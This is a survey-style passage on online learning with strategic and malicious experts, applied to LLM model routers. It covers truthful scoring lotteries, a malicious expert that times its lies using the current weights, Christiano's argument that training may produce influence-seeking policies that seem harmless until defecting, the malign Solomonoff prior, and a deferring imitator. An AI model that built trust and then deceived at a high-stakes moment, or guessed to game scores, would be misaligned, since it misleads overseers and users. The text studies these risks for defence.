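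The regret of this version grows as T^(2/3), compared with √T when experts are honest. Over a million rounds, that is 10,000 against 1,000, ignoring constants. Mortazavi and colleagues proved that a better analysis can't close the gap, because for any setting of the algorithm's parameters, some sequence of losses forces regret of order T^(2/3) in a long enough run.

Their lower bound applies only to this algorithm, and others do better. In *Incentive-compatible Bandits*, Zimmert and Marinov (2024) slightly reduce each observed loss before the update, with larger reductions for experts the system rarely picks. With K experts, this lowers regret to order √(KT ln K). Another of their algorithms reaches nearly the same rate without dividing by probabilities. So for experts who care only about the next round, ensuring truthfulness adds little regret, even under bandit feedback.

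### Looking beyond the next round

An expert may also care about being selected in later rounds. In *Efficient Competitions and Online Learning with Strategic Forecasters*, Frongillo, Gomez and colleagues (2021) prove that multiplicative weights with quadratic scores is nearly truthful however each expert values selection in different future rounds. When η is below 1/4, for any report more than 4η away from the expert's belief, some other report does better whatever the other experts say. This is because a single forecast barely changes the total weight when η is small, so an expert's share is almost linear in its score.

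With ten experts and 10,000 rounds, the recommended η is about 0.005, so sensible reports stay within about two percentage points of the experts' beliefs. The regret, now measured against the best expert's beliefs, is at most 2√(10T ln n), or about 960 points. This is roughly three times the 303-point bound for honest experts.

The theorem assumes that experts never revise their beliefs in response to one another and that they treat their rivals' reports as fixed when planning their own. Experts can still gain slightly by misreporting, and Frongillo and colleagues note that they may waste effort pursuing that gain instead of improving their forecasts.

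*No-Regret Online Prediction with Strategic Experts* (Sadeghi and Fazel, 2023) extends the approach to systems that pick several experts at once. One of its methods adds random noise to each expert's total loss and picks the experts with the lowest noisy totals. This method is approximately truthful with Laplace noise but not with Gaussian noise, which has thinner tails.

### A lottery that is exactly truthful

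Until recently, nobody had found a mechanism that was exactly truthful for experts who look ahead and that also had vanishing average regret. Komiyama, Mehta and Mortazavi (2025), in *No-Regret Incentive-Compatible Online Learning under Exact Truthfulness with Non-Myopic Experts*, found one. It uses a lottery in which winning is bad. Before each choice among N experts, the system does the following:

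1. For every past event, draw one of the N experts at random.
2. Give that expert a penalty point with probability 1/2 + loss/4, where the loss is its loss on that event under a strictly proper rule. Nobody else can get a point for that event.
3. Select the expert with the fewest points, breaking ties at random.

After the next outcome, the system discards the points and runs the lottery again for every event so far. Suppose one of three experts has a loss of 0.04 on each event and another has a loss of 0.64. When the lottery draws the first, it gets a point with probability 0.51, and when it draws the second, the probability is 0.66. After 300 events, their expected totals are 51 and 66 points.

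An expert's forecast of an event affects only its own chance of getting a point in the lottery. This chance rises linearly with the expert's loss, so honesty minimises it. Having fewer points helps the expert in every future round, so honesty is in its interest whichever rounds it cares about. Drawing the points afresh also always gives an expert with a terrible record some chance of selection, so it still has a reason to be honest.

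Running a separate draw for every expert on every event would let experts gain by misreporting, even though it would use more of the available information. Rivals would be more likely to get points under some outcomes than others, so an expert could tailor its report to the outcomes where a point matters most. With a single draw per event, if the lottery draws an expert for an event, no rival can get a point for that event.

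The drawback of this design is that the system uses only one expert's loss per event. Its regret is of order √(TN) log T, compared with √(T ln N) for honest experts. With 100 experts (N) and 10,000 events (T), √(TN) is 1,000 and √(T ln N) is about 215. Komiyama and colleagues conjecture that no exactly truthful mechanism of this kind can beat √(TN), but have not proved it.

Under bandit feedback, the mechanism selects an expert at random in a fraction (N/T)^(1/3) of the rounds, and only these exploration rounds count in the lottery. With ten models and 10,000 queries, about 10% would go to a random model. The regret is of order T^(2/3)N^(1/3), again times log T. If the system can also consult one extra random expert each round, the rate returns to √(TN). A router could do this by also sending every query to a second, randomly chosen model.

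The mechanism is truthful only if experts regard events as independent, meaning that they believe the outcome and the other experts' reports in one round carry no information about those in any other round. Komiyama and colleagues show why this matters with an example of two experts. Suppose your rival has forecast a 90% chance of rain. You think the chance is 50%, but you also think that a dry day would show that your rival's method is broken and will keep failing. You can then win later only if today is dry, so you do better by reporting less than 50%, which scores higher on a dry day.

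This assumption seems doubtful for language models. A model that gets one question about tax law wrong is probably more likely to get the next one wrong too, and a strategic competitor could take that into account.

### When only the winner counts

This lottery came out of research on forecasting competitions, which usually give the prize to whoever has the highest total score. A router that always uses the model at the top of a leaderboard works the same way. Proper scoring rules don't ensure truthful reports in such a contest, because contestants care about finishing first rather than about their expected score.

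*Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) describes two forecasters, one who believes that an event has an 80% chance of happening and another who believes it has a 90% chance. If both are honest, the first wins only if the event doesn't happen, which she thinks has a 20% chance. If she instead reports more than 90%, she wins if the event happens, which she thinks has an 80% chance.

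The best forecaster may have no chance of winning if they report honestly. In an example from Frongillo and colleagues, an event has a true probability of 50%. Alice reports 50%, Bob reports 90%, and Charlie reports 10%. Bob wins if the event happens, and Charlie wins if it doesn't.

People do respond to this incentive. Andrew Landgraf won a 2017 contest on Kaggle, a machine-learning competition website, for predicting college basketball results. He told Kaggle afterwards that he had modelled both the games and his competitors' likely entries, then searched for the entry with the best chance of a prize.

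Witkowski and colleagues prove that a competition needs some randomness to be strictly truthful. Without it, the contest has only a finite number of possible results, whereas a forecaster can report any of infinitely many probabilities. Some false reports must therefore do just as well as the truth. For a single event with n forecasters, they propose drawing the winner at random, with

chance of winning = 1/n + (own score − average score of the others)/n.

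For many events, they run one such lottery per event and give the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. Luck plays a large part in who wins. With 100 forecasters, their original analysis required about a million events to be confident of picking someone whose accuracy was within 0.1 of the best. The 2017 basketball contest had 442 forecasters and only about 2,300 events. Frongillo and colleagues showed that the number of events needed grows roughly as n log n for n forecasters. They also showed that it grows only as log n if the organiser draws the winner using multiplicative weights, though the contest is then approximately rather than exactly truthful.

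Monroe, Thilagar and colleagues (2024) show in *Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions* that an ordinary contest can reward misreporting even when it has enough events for luck to even out. Weak forecasters exaggerate because they need luck to win, while a forecaster who is far ahead hedges, giving up some expected score to protect the lead.

In their example, one forecaster knows which way each of many biased coins tends to fall, and the others know nothing and report 50% every time. Suppose each coin has a 90% chance of landing on its likelier side. If the informed forecaster honestly reports 90%, it beats the others as long as fewer than 30% of the coins land on the unlikely side. If it reports 70% instead, it wins as long as fewer than 40% do. Misreporting therefore raises its chance of winning, even though its expected loss per coin rises from 0.09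 to 0.13.

That gain becomes tiny with hundreds of coins, since the informed forecaster would almost certainly win anyway. But the misreport stays at 20 percentage points and still beats any report close to the truth. A system that picked its winner this way could therefore choose the right forecaster and still receive distorted probabilities. Monroe and colleagues also find that two contestants stay roughly truthful if both think they have a real chance of winning and are uncertain enough about the outcomes and about each other's reports.

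### Guessing and abstaining

These theorems assume that experts seek weight and that the system eventually learns what happened. The system can check a forecast of rain or a basketball game within days, but many questions that people ask language models have no such outcome, so it has to rely on a judge's verdict. A proper scoring rule then rewards an honest forecast of the verdict. If a model is 90% sure that its answer is right but expects only a 40% chance that the judge will accept it, its best report is 40%.

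The theorems also don't show that any language model seeks weight. But developers train and choose models by their scores, so a model can acquire high-scoring habits, such as guessing, without aiming for influence.

Suppose a model has a 20% chance of answering a question correctly. If a correct answer scores 1 point and a wrong answer or "I don't know" scores 0, guessing is better because it scores 0.2 on average. If a wrong answer loses 1 point, guessing scores 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6 on average, so abstaining is better. In general, if a wrong answer loses c points, guessing scores higher on average only when the chance of being right is above c/(1 + c). With no penalty, this threshold is 0, so guessing is better whenever the model has any chance of being right.

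Now suppose two models can each reliably answer 60 of 100 questions. On the other 40, one guesses, with a 20% chance of being right each time, and the other abstains.

| | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" | Score if errors cost nothing | Score if errors cost 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guesses | 68 | 32 | 0 | 68 | 36 |
| Abstains | 60 | 0 | 40 | 60 | 60 |

When wrong answers carry no penalty, the guessing model leads by 0.08 points per question. Under multiplicative weights with η = 0.1 and equal starting weights, it would hold more than 99.9% of the weight after 1,000 questions. The system would then give slightly more correct answers than the abstaining model would, but it would also give 32 wrong answers per 100 questions instead of none. Whether this is an improvement depends on how much harm a wrong answer does, which the score does not measure.

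Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that models keep making confident false statements partly because common evaluations reward guessing. They compare models to students taking an exam with no penalty for wrong answers. Nearly all of the ten widely used benchmarks they examined gave no credit for "I don't know". They argue that adding a few special tests for false statements won't help much while the main benchmarks keep rewarding guesses.

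They propose stating a confidence threshold t in the question and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. At t = 0.75, an error loses 3 points, so answering raises the expected score only if the model is more than 75% sure. This rewards honesty about whether the model's confidence is above the threshold but, unlike quadratic loss, doesn't reward reporting the exact probability.

Leading models differ widely in how often they guess on questions they can't answer correctly. The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures this with its AA-Omniscience test and calls it the "hallucination rate". *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...* (November 2026) reports a rate of 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort. *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...* (October 2026) reports 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort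 and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

These rates differ between models, so a router's scoring rule can favor some models over others. If the router counts only correct answers, a model gets no credit for admitting that it doesn't know. We can't tell from the rates why the models differ, or whether scoring rules had anything to do with it.

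## Building a good record and spending it later

The truthful mechanisms in the previous section work on experts whose goal is to be selected. A malicious expert might seek weight only so that it can give a wrong answer when that would do the most damage, even if it then loses the weight. Multiplicative weights depends only on past scores, so such an expert can build up weight by answering well for a long time before giving the wrong answer.

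### One honest expert and one malicious expert

*Malicious Experts Versus the Multiplicative Weights Algorithm in Online Prediction* (Bayraktar, Poor and Zhang, 2020) studies two experts who answer a series of yes-or-no questions. The honest expert is right with probability μ in each round, independently of earlier rounds. The malicious expert knows the right answer, μ and the current weights, but not whether the honest expert will be right in the current round. Each round, it either gives the right answer or lies, aiming to maximize the system's total loss.

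The system outputs the weighted average of the two answers, counting yes as 1 and no as 0. Its loss is the distance between this average and the truth. After each round, it multiplies the weight of any expert that was wrong by ε, a number between 0 and 1. If the malicious expert has a share ρ of the weight, there are four possible results:

| | Honest expert right | Honest expert wrong |
|---|---|---|
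| Malicious expert tells the truth | Loss 0, share stays at ρ | Loss 1 − ρ, share rises |
| Malicious expert lies | Loss ρ, share falls to g(ρ) | Loss 1, share stays at ρ |

Here g(ρ) = ερ/(ερ + 1 − ρ). With ε = 0.5, if the malicious expert lies and the honest expert doesn't make the same error, the malicious expert's weight falls from one half to one third.

Etesami, Kiyavash and Poor had shown earlier that if the malicious expert must choose its lies before the first round, it can't push the long-run average loss above 1 − μ, the honest expert's error rate. Suppose μ = 0.8 and the malicious expert tells the truth for 8,000 rounds and then lies for 2,000. When it starts lying, it has made no errors and the honest expert has made about 1,600, so it has nearly all the weight. But each lie reduces that lead, which is gone after about 2,000 lies. The system loses about 2,000 points in 10,000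 rounds, the same as the honest expert.

The malicious expert can do better by watching the weights. Bayraktar and colleagues analyse a simple strategy in which it lies when its share is ρ and tells the truth when its share is g(ρ). After a lie, its share falls to g(ρ) with probability μ. If that happens, it tells the truth until the honest expert makes a mistake, which raises its share back to ρ. In the long run, it spends a fraction 1 − μ of the rounds at ρ and μ at g(ρ).

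The expected loss is 1 − μ + μρ in a round at ρ and (1 − μ)(1 − g(ρ)) in a round at g(ρ). Weighting these by how often they occur gives

average loss = 1 − μ + μ(1 − μ)(ρ − g(ρ)).

With μ = 0.8, ε = 0.5 and ρ = 0.5, the malicious expert lies in 20% of rounds. The expected loss is 0.6 in those rounds and 0.133 in the others, so the average is about 0.227, compared with 0.20 for a policy fixed in advance. Over 10,000 rounds, the system loses about 267 more points than it would by following either expert alone.

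Both experts are right 80% of the time, so an audit that compared their accuracy would find no difference. All of the extra loss comes from timing, because the malicious expert has half the weight when it lies and only a third when it tells the truth.

Bayraktar and colleagues also prove that no strategy can push the long-run average loss above 1 − μ², or 0.36 in this example. They don't show that any strategy reaches this bound, and the alternating strategy isn't necessarily the best. The alternating strategy gains more when the system penalizes errors harshly, because its share then differs more between truths and lies. The average loss is about 0.265 with a harsh penalty (ε = 0.1) and 0.204 with a mild one (ε = 0.9).

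### An update that removes the advantage

Reducing the effect of each error over successive rounds can therefore protect the system. In round t, an adaptive version of the algorithm gives each expert a weight of exp(−η × its total loss so far), with a learning rate η of √(8 ln 2 / t). An error lowers an expert's weight by about 21% around round 100 and about 2% around round 10,000.

With this rule, the system's total loss over T rounds exceeds the better expert's by at most 2√(T ln 2 / 2) + √(ln 2 / 8). For 10,000 rounds that is about 118 points, which limits the average loss in the example to about 0.212. For a million rounds the limit is about 0.201. So the malicious expert's advantage disappears in the long run, though it may still gain something over a short run.

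The system has to recompute the weights from total losses each time. The formula that Bayraktar and colleagues give keeps the old weights and applies the milder penalty only to new errors. This breaks the guarantee, because late errors then reduce an expert's weight less than early ones. With μ = 0.8, a malicious expert could tell the truth for 6,400 rounds, lie for the next 3,600, and keep most of the weight almost until the end. The system would lose nearly 3,600 points, while the honest expert would lose about 2,000.

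### When one round matters more than the rest

So far we have assumed that all errors are equally serious. In practice, a system might answer thousands of routine questions and then one with much higher stakes. A regret bound counts an error on that question the same as any other.

Suppose a system with two components, A and B, answers 10,000 queries, and query 5,001 matters as much as 1,000 ordinary ones. A gets only the important query wrong, while B gets it right but makes 200 errors, spread evenly across the ordinary queries. If the system uses Hedge with η = 0.1 and counts all errors equally, A has 99.995% of the weight when the important query arrives. A's error then lowers its share by less than 0.001 percentage points.

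| | Errors | Errors weighted by importance |
|---|---|---|
| A alone | 1 | 1,000 |
| B alone | 200 | 200 |
| System, counting all errors equally | about 8 | about 1,007 |
| System, scaling errors by importance | about 100 | about 600 |

The first system has a regret of only 7 if we count its errors, but it does about five times as badly as B if we weight them by importance.

In the last row, the system multiplies each loss by the query's importance. Hedge's guarantee requires losses between 0 and 1, so the system also divides by the largest importance it expects, here 1,000. An ordinary error then counts as 0.001. A's perfect record on ordinary queries barely raises its weight, so A and B have almost equal shares when the important query arrives. The drawback is that the system learns very little from ordinary queries.

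Scaling losses by importance requires an upper limit on importance, set in advance. If the limit is 100 and a query of importance 1,000 arrives, the scaled loss can reach 10, and the guarantee no longer applies. If the limit is a million, ordinary errors hardly affect the weights. The system also needs each query's importance by the time it updates the weights, or before answering if it is to take extra care with the query. A component that is better than the system at recognising importance can save its errors for the important queries.

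Even correct scaling gives a weak guarantee. For two components and 10,000 rounds, the standard bound is about 167 points of scaled loss. That is equivalent to 167,000 ordinary errors, while all 10,000 queries together are worth only about 11,000 ordinary errors.

There may also be no sensible upper limit on how bad an outcome can be. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021) note in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* that earlier guarantees for systems that learn by imitating people assume such a limit. They argue that the rarest events can be far worse than common ones, partly because people work hard to keep devastating events rare.

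### Why training might produce influence-seekers

These examples don't explain why a pool would contain a component that builds up weight in order to misuse it. Someone might put one there deliberately, but the AI researcher Paul Christiano (2019) argues in *What failure looks like* that ordinary training could also produce one.

Machine learning tries out a huge number of policies, or ways of choosing actions, and keeps those that score well on a training objective. As the technology improves, some of these policies will probably understand the world in detail and adapt their behaviour to achieve goals. If one of them seeks influence, it will score well, because scoring well is a good way to get influence. Its score then won't distinguish it from a policy that pursues the intended goal.

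The two behave differently once the influence-seeker has more to gain from breaking the rules than from keeping its good record. In Christiano's scenario, this happens when society depends so heavily on automated systems that it couldn't recover if many of them failed at once. Until then, influence-seeking systems mostly make themselves useful and look harmless.

Selection doesn't favour influence-seekers if they only score as well as other models, though. By the covariance formula, reweighting leaves a trait's average unchanged if the trait is uncorrelated with the score. The argument therefore depends heavily on how often training produces influence-seekers in the first place, and Christiano writes that he doesn't know.

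One reason to expect influence-seeking policies is that influence is useful for many goals, whereas the intended goal is a narrow target. But training changes policies gradually, so it might arrive at a policy that roughly does the right thing before influence-seeking is sophisticated enough to improve the score. Christiano replies that such a policy could still drift toward influence-seeking later, since a little more of it might then raise the score as much as a slightly better grasp of the goal would. He finds it very plausible that influence-seeking would appear by default. He presents no experiments, and the argument concerns systems more capable than those of 2019.

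Influence-seekers would have a clear advantage wherever the score departs from what the designers want. A policy that cares about the task might accept a lower score to give a more accurate answer, but one that cares only about influence has no reason to. Christiano warns that tests for good character can therefore make matters worse. If designers give more influence to systems that "seem nice and straightforward", seeming so becomes the best way to gain it. To detect influence-seekers, designers need to know something that the influence-seekers don't, or reason better than they do.

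### A thought experiment about an ideal predictor

Christiano had made a related argument in 2016 about hypotheses inside an idealised predictor. The argument is a thought experiment that tests whether a system can go wrong even if it scores its components only on how accurately they predict. Nobody can build such a predictor, and no existing router or ensemble works this way.

The predictor uses Solomonoff induction, which treats every possible computer program as a hypothesis about where the data come from. A program's starting weight halves with every extra bit of length, so a program ten bits shorter than another starts with 1,024 times as much weight. These starting weights form a universal prior, which the predictor updates by Bayes' law as data arrive. No computer can do this exactly, because it would have to deal with every possible program, including those that run forever.

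Mark Xu (2020), in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, sets out the argument in detail. Its main steps are:

1. Some very short programs simulate whole universes with simple laws. Xu guesses that between 10 and 1,000 bytes could specify a universe in which intelligent life evolves, along with a rule for reading data out of it.
2. The inhabitants gradually gain control of their universe and discover that a simple program could produce it.
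3. They reason that someone elsewhere may be using a universal prior to make important decisions, and that their own actions could affect its predictions.
4. They make the data that the program reads out match what this person has observed so far. Their program therefore predicts well and keeps its weight.
5. When an important decision comes up, they change the data in order to steer it.

The inhabitants act like a malicious expert who tells the truth until a lie is worth more. This matters only if their program has enough weight to compete with one that describes the real source of the data. Any such program has to specify where in a universe to read the data, which can take many bits.

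Xu argues that the inhabitants have an advantage because they can concentrate on the predictors worth influencing. As a guess, one universe in a million to a billion might use a version of the prior that favours them, and one decision in a thousand might be important. On those guesses, ignoring all the others would multiply their program's weight in the cases they care about by a billion to a trillion, the same gain as making the program about 30 to 40 bits shorter.

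### Objections to the thought experiment

Solomonoff induction has a performance guarantee much like the one for a market of Kelly bettors. If a program of K bits gives the true probabilities, the predictor's total logarithmic loss exceeds that program's by at most about K bits on average, however long the sequence. Misleading predictions add to this excess loss, so no program can keep misleading the predictor forever. A review published with Xu's essay concludes that enough data would solve the problem, although nobody can compute how much that is.

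The same review points out that the guarantee applies only to data from a computable source. If the predictor's own output affects what happens next, the source includes an uncomputable predictor, and the guarantee may fail. A reply to the review raises the simpler problem that the hypotheses could mislead the predictor only on important decisions for which it never learns the right answer or cannot recover afterward. The guarantee limits total loss on the data the predictor sees, but doesn't account for how much depends on each prediction.

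Xu argues that a program that predicts well and then turns harmful needs no extra instructions for the change, so it need not be longer than one that always predicts well. The program contains only the simple laws of a universe, and the change follows from the goals of beings who evolve there.

Beings in many universes might try this with different goals, so their efforts could cancel out. Xu answers that weight falls so steeply with program length that one simple universe might dominate any given decision. Even if a hundred universes had equal influence, each could act with 1% probability, which would usually avoid a conflict.

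Cohen and Hutter, in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, argue that a harmless hypothesis would outcompete the scheming one, which simulates beings who imitate well at first and turn harmful later. To choose what to imitate, the beings must sample from some distribution over important and exploitable worlds. But another program could sample from this distribution directly, without simulating any beings. It would explain the past data equally well, and it would contain nothing with a reason to turn harmful. They claim that it would also be much simpler, since the scheming program has to specify the beings, who then have to specify the same world and the same location within it.

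Christiano answers that describing this distribution directly may take more bits than describing simple laws under which intelligent life evolves. The distribution depends on who uses the universal prior, so the direct program would need some description of the prior. Neither side can settle the disagreement by calculation, because nobody has written the programs whose lengths are in dispute. Cohen and Hutter also doubt that intelligent beings would bother. They would have to be "immune to concerns of futility, unverifiability, and expense", since they would never find out whether the plan had worked.

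The argument may not be coherent. The beings live inside a computable program, so they can't compute the universal prior or exactly simulate someone who uses it. They could study people who use an approximation, but a practical approximation would probably favour fast programs, and a program that simulates an entire universe is very slow. Xu accepts that penalising slow programs might reduce the beings' weight, but doubts that it would always remove them. Defenders say that the beings could draw general conclusions without an exact simulation, as a chess player can anticipate an opponent without simulating the opponent's brain. No one has given a formal model in which such conclusions are precise enough to steer a decision.

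People also disagree about what the argument implies for real AI. In *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument*, David Matolcsi (2024) thinks Solomonoff induction isn't essential and a more general argument can replace it. According to Cohen and Hutter, Christiano considers his argument possibly rather than likely correct for the advanced systems people will actually build.

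### Acting only when the leading hypotheses agree

A system can reduce these risks by refusing to let any single hypothesis decide, however good its record. Cohen and colleagues designed an imitator that works this way. It learns to act as a human demonstrator would, and at any step it can ask the demonstrator to choose the action instead. Its hypotheses are models of the demonstrator, which it weights by Bayes' law. At each step it does the following:

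1. Rank the models by weight and keep each one whose weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and all the models above it.
2. For each possible action, find the lowest probability that any of these leading models gives it.
3. Take each action with that lowest probability, and use whatever probability is left over to ask the demonstrator.

Suppose there are two possible actions. One leading model gives them probabilities of 90% and 10%, and another gives them 80% and 20%. The lowest probabilities for the two actions are 80% and 10%, which add up to 90%, so the imitator asks for help the remaining 10% of the time. If a third leading model gives them 10% and 90%, the lowest probabilities are 10% and 10%, and the imitator asks for help 80% of the time.

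A model that suddenly recommends something harmful can therefore make the imitator ask for help, but it can't make the imitator act on its recommendation alone. As long as the true model of the demonstrator is among the leading models, the imitator is never more likely to choose an action by itself than the demonstrator would be. Cohen and colleagues prove that the true model stays among the leading models forever with a probability of at least 1 − α/w, where w is its starting weight. If w is one in a million and α is one in a billion, this probability is at least 99.9%.

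They also prove that events that would be sufficiently unlikely under the demonstrator remain unlikely under the imitator, if the true model stays among the leading ones. The designers don't need to list the bad events or estimate how bad they are, which avoids the scaling problem. But the bound is weak, because as an event becomes rarer under the demonstrator, the limit on its probability under the imitator falls much more slowly.

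### The cost in deferrals

Asking for help takes up the demonstrator's time. Cohen and colleagues prove that the imitator asks less and less often, though it may never stop completely. Their bound limits the expected sum, over all steps, of the cube of the probability of asking. For A possible actions, the limit is

A × (24/w + 12)/α³.

With two actions and the values of w and α above, the bound is about 5 × 10³⁴, far too large to guarantee anything useful in practice. A smaller α makes the imitator safer, but dividing α by ten multiplies the bound by a thousand.

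The imitator did much better in a simulation. It worked for a travel agency and chose four features of a restaurant, such as whether it had a Michelin star, for three clients who would each quit if the choices clearly didn't match their tastes. The imitator considered 531,441 models of the demonstrator, with α set to 10⁻¹⁴. At one point, the leading models gave one combination of features probabilities from 11% to 44%, so the imitator chose it with a probability of 11%.

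In 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, no client ever quit, and it asked for help about 487 times per run. That was about 4% of the roughly 12,300 steps per run that required a recommendation. The test was easy because the true model was always on the list.

The guarantees require a model on the list to match the person exactly, which is unlikely for a real person. Cohen and colleagues regard this as one of the main weaknesses of their results. The guarantees also require α to be well below the true model's starting weight, which designers can only estimate. If a scheming model were 30 bits shorter than the true one and predicted equally well, it would have about a billion times as much weight. The true model would then count as a leading model only if α were below about one in a billion.

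The choice of α would also matter in the example with components A and B. A system that answered only when both agreed would ask for help about 100 times in the first 5,000 queries, and again on the important query, which A gets wrong. But by then B has only 0.0045% of the weight, so if α were higher than that, the system would no longer consult B and would give A's wrong answer.

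## What model routers count as good performance

Model routers can rarely check answers as directly as the system in the previous section, which later learned whether its experts were right. Depending on how developers trained the router, a good record can mean correct answers on a benchmark, votes from the public, high ratings from a judge model, or users who don't switch to something else.

### How developers train a router

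Developers usually start with a log of queries that every model in the pool has answered, with a price and a quality score for each answer. They use it to train a small program that predicts how well each model would answer a new query. Moslem and Kelleher describe many ways to do this. One finds the most similar past queries and looks up how each model did on them. Another, IRT-Router, uses ideas from the theory of exams to estimate each model's ability and each query's difficulty, then predicts the chance of a correct answer from the two.

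When a query arrives, many routers choose the model with the highest value of

predicted quality − λ × predicted cost.

The number λ sets how much quality the operator will give up to save money. Suppose a cheap model has a 70% chance of being right and costs $0.001, and a strong one has a 90% chance and costs $0.02. At λ = 5, the cheap model scores 0.695 and the strong one 0.80, so the query goes to the strong one. At λ = 20, they score 0.68 and 0.50, so it goes to the cheap one. *Dynamic LLM Routers are Often Misguided* (Wang, White and colleagues, 2026) points out that if the predictions are accurate, no other rule gets more correct answers for the same expected cost.

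Most published routers learn once from such a log and then stay fixed. Complete logs are expensive because someone has to run and grade every model on every query. *Learning to Route LLMs from Bandit Feedback* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) trains a router called BaRP that learns only from the result of the model it picks. The reward is the answer's quality minus its cost, and the operator can change the weight on each without retraining. Over eight tasks, BaRP averaged 70.8% at about a seventh of the cost of always using the largest model, which averaged 68.5%. BaRP also beat two routers that had learned from complete logs.

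Wei and colleagues simulated BaRP's feedback by taking complete logs and hiding the scores of the models that BaRP didn't choose. After training, BaRP stops learning and always picks the model it rates highest. LLM Bandit, another router from 2025, needs every model's score during training, despite its name. OrcaRouter's online mode, described earlier, keeps learning from the queries it serves.

A model behind a fixed router gains influence by scoring well in the router's training log. Its performance in service doesn't change that influence until someone retrains the router, even if its answers get worse.

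Developers can also train a router on records of past use, but those records are biased. If an earlier router sent the hard queries to the strongest model, that model's average score may look worse than it should. Moslem and Kelleher describe a method by Tsiourvas and colleagues that uses causal inference to correct for this.

### What the score measures

The most direct signal is whether a model's answer passes a check for correctness. Such checks work for math problems with known answers or code that has to pass tests, but many requests have no answer key.

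RouteLLM, an influential early router, used human preferences instead. It chose between a strong model and a weak one by predicting how likely the strong one was to win a comparison. Its training data came from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors vote for the better of two models' answers. Its developers then added comparisons by a judge model, which Moslem and Kelleher say improved the router substantially. Two versions did very well on a test called MT Bench, but that test also uses a judge model, so a high score could partly reflect a closer match to how judge models rate answers.

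Judge models are cheaper than human raters, and some routers, such as Hybrid-LLM and Arch-Router, learned only from preferences that a language model generated. Others combined signals, as BaRP did by scoring quality with exact-match accuracy on some tasks and GPT-4 ratings on more open-ended ones.

User behaviour is the easiest signal for a large service to collect. Mahmood (2026) notes in *Routing, Cascades, and User Choice for LLMs* that a provider can treat a follow-up prompt as a sign that the first answer failed. But a user may also ask a follow-up question because the answer was interesting, and a user who believes a wrong answer may never complain.

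The covariance formula implies that these errors reduce accuracy only if they favour the less accurate models by enough. Having experts grade some of the same answers can show whether they do. Meta-Router, which Moslem and Kelleher describe briefly, combines a small set of reliable labels with a large set of biased preferences. It treats the kind of label much as a medical trial treats a drug, and removes the label's effect on the score as bias.

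Suppose experts grade 100 legal answers that the public has also rated, and the public's ratings of one model turn out to be 12 points too high. The developers can subtract 12 points from that model's public rating on other legal questions. They can't apply the same correction to medical questions, where the bias may be different. The method also depends on the experts being right, and on the sampled questions resembling those the router will face.

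### The GPT-5 router

Many people first used a model router in August 2025, when OpenAI put one in ChatGPT. *Introducing GPT-5* (2025) describes a router that chooses between a fast model for most questions and a reasoning model for harder ones. The router based its choice on the type and complexity of the conversation, the tools needed, and explicit requests such as "think hard about this". OpenAI trained the router continuously on signals that included users switching models, how often people preferred a response, and measured correctness.

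The first two of these signals come from what users do or like. OpenAI hasn't published how much each signal counted, how it measured correctness in ordinary conversations, or whether the training also penalised cost. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the router ever favoured agreeable answers over accurate ones.

Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI fixed faulty routing and brought back an older model, GPT-4o, after an uproar over the launch. Some users suspected OpenAI of steering expensive requests to cheaper models, according to The Decoder. But OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said shortly after the launch that use of the reasoning models had risen from under 1% to 7% among free users, and from 7% to 24% among Plus subscribers.

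On 11 December 2025, OpenAI removed automatic switching to the reasoning model for free users and subscribers to Go, a cheap paid plan. According to the release note quoted by Gizmodo, these users would get GPT-5.2 Instant by default and could still select the reasoning model themselves. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits* summarises WIRED's reporting on the reasons. A source told WIRED that the router had reduced the number of daily users, because reasoning models can take minutes to answer. OpenAI said feedback showed that free and Go users preferred the standard chat. Reasoning models also cost more to run.

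None of these reasons concerns accuracy. If WIRED's source is right, the fast model regained its share of queries partly because people kept coming back to it. That is a form of selection for engagement, but the company made the choice, and nothing suggests that either model did anything to cause it.

Automatic switching continued elsewhere for a while. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 in ChatGPT*, a help page from 2026, still described it, along with a setting to turn it off. In August 2026, OpenAI gave Plus and Pro subscribers a slider to choose how much thought goes into an answer, and gave free users a Think button. According to a later OpenAI help page, Instant no longer moves complex requests to a higher thinking level on Plus and Pro, even if the user types "think harder". ChatGPT can still switch automatically for safety.

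Which model answers in ChatGPT now depends largely on what the user pays. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026), when GPT-6 launched in October 2026, free users and Go subscribers got GPT-6 Luna, and all other paying users got GPT-6 Sol.

### How an early lead can last

A router that learns from its own choices can get stuck with the worse model. In the earlier two-model example, model A is right 80% of the time and model B 70%. Suppose the router tries each model once, then always uses the one with the higher average accuracy so far.

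There is a 0.20 × 0.70 = 14% chance that A gets its first query wrong and B gets its first one right. A's average is then 0 and B's can never fall back to 0, so the router never tries A again. Over 10,000 queries, it gives about 1,000 fewer correct answers than if it had used A. The router can also get stuck more slowly, for example if A starts with one right answer and several wrong ones. With full feedback the router wouldn't stay stuck, because A's correct answers would still count toward its average.

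Exploration solves the problem by sending some queries to models that don't currently look best. Suppose the router picks a model at random for 5% of queries, so that A gets 2.5% of them. After eight more tries, which take about 320 queries, A will on average have about 6.4 right answers out of nine, or 71%, which is enough to overtake B. The router then has to keep sending 2.5% of its queries to B, which lowers its accuracy by a quarter of a percentage point.

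Wei and colleagues encourage exploration by giving BaRP a small bonus for spreading its choices over several models, but only during training. If an operator let BaRP keep learning after deployment while it always picked the top model, BaRP could get stuck in the same way.

Exploration supplies missing data but can't correct a biased score. Users in the two-model example approve of B more often, so a router that scores models by approval will still settle on B, and exploring will usually get it there sooner.

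### When the favourite also gets more training

So far, the models have stayed the same while the router learned about them. In a mixture-of-experts model, the router and its components learn together. This is a single network that contains many smaller networks, called experts, and a router that decides how much each expert contributes to a given input. (It is not a mixture of agents, which combines separate models.)

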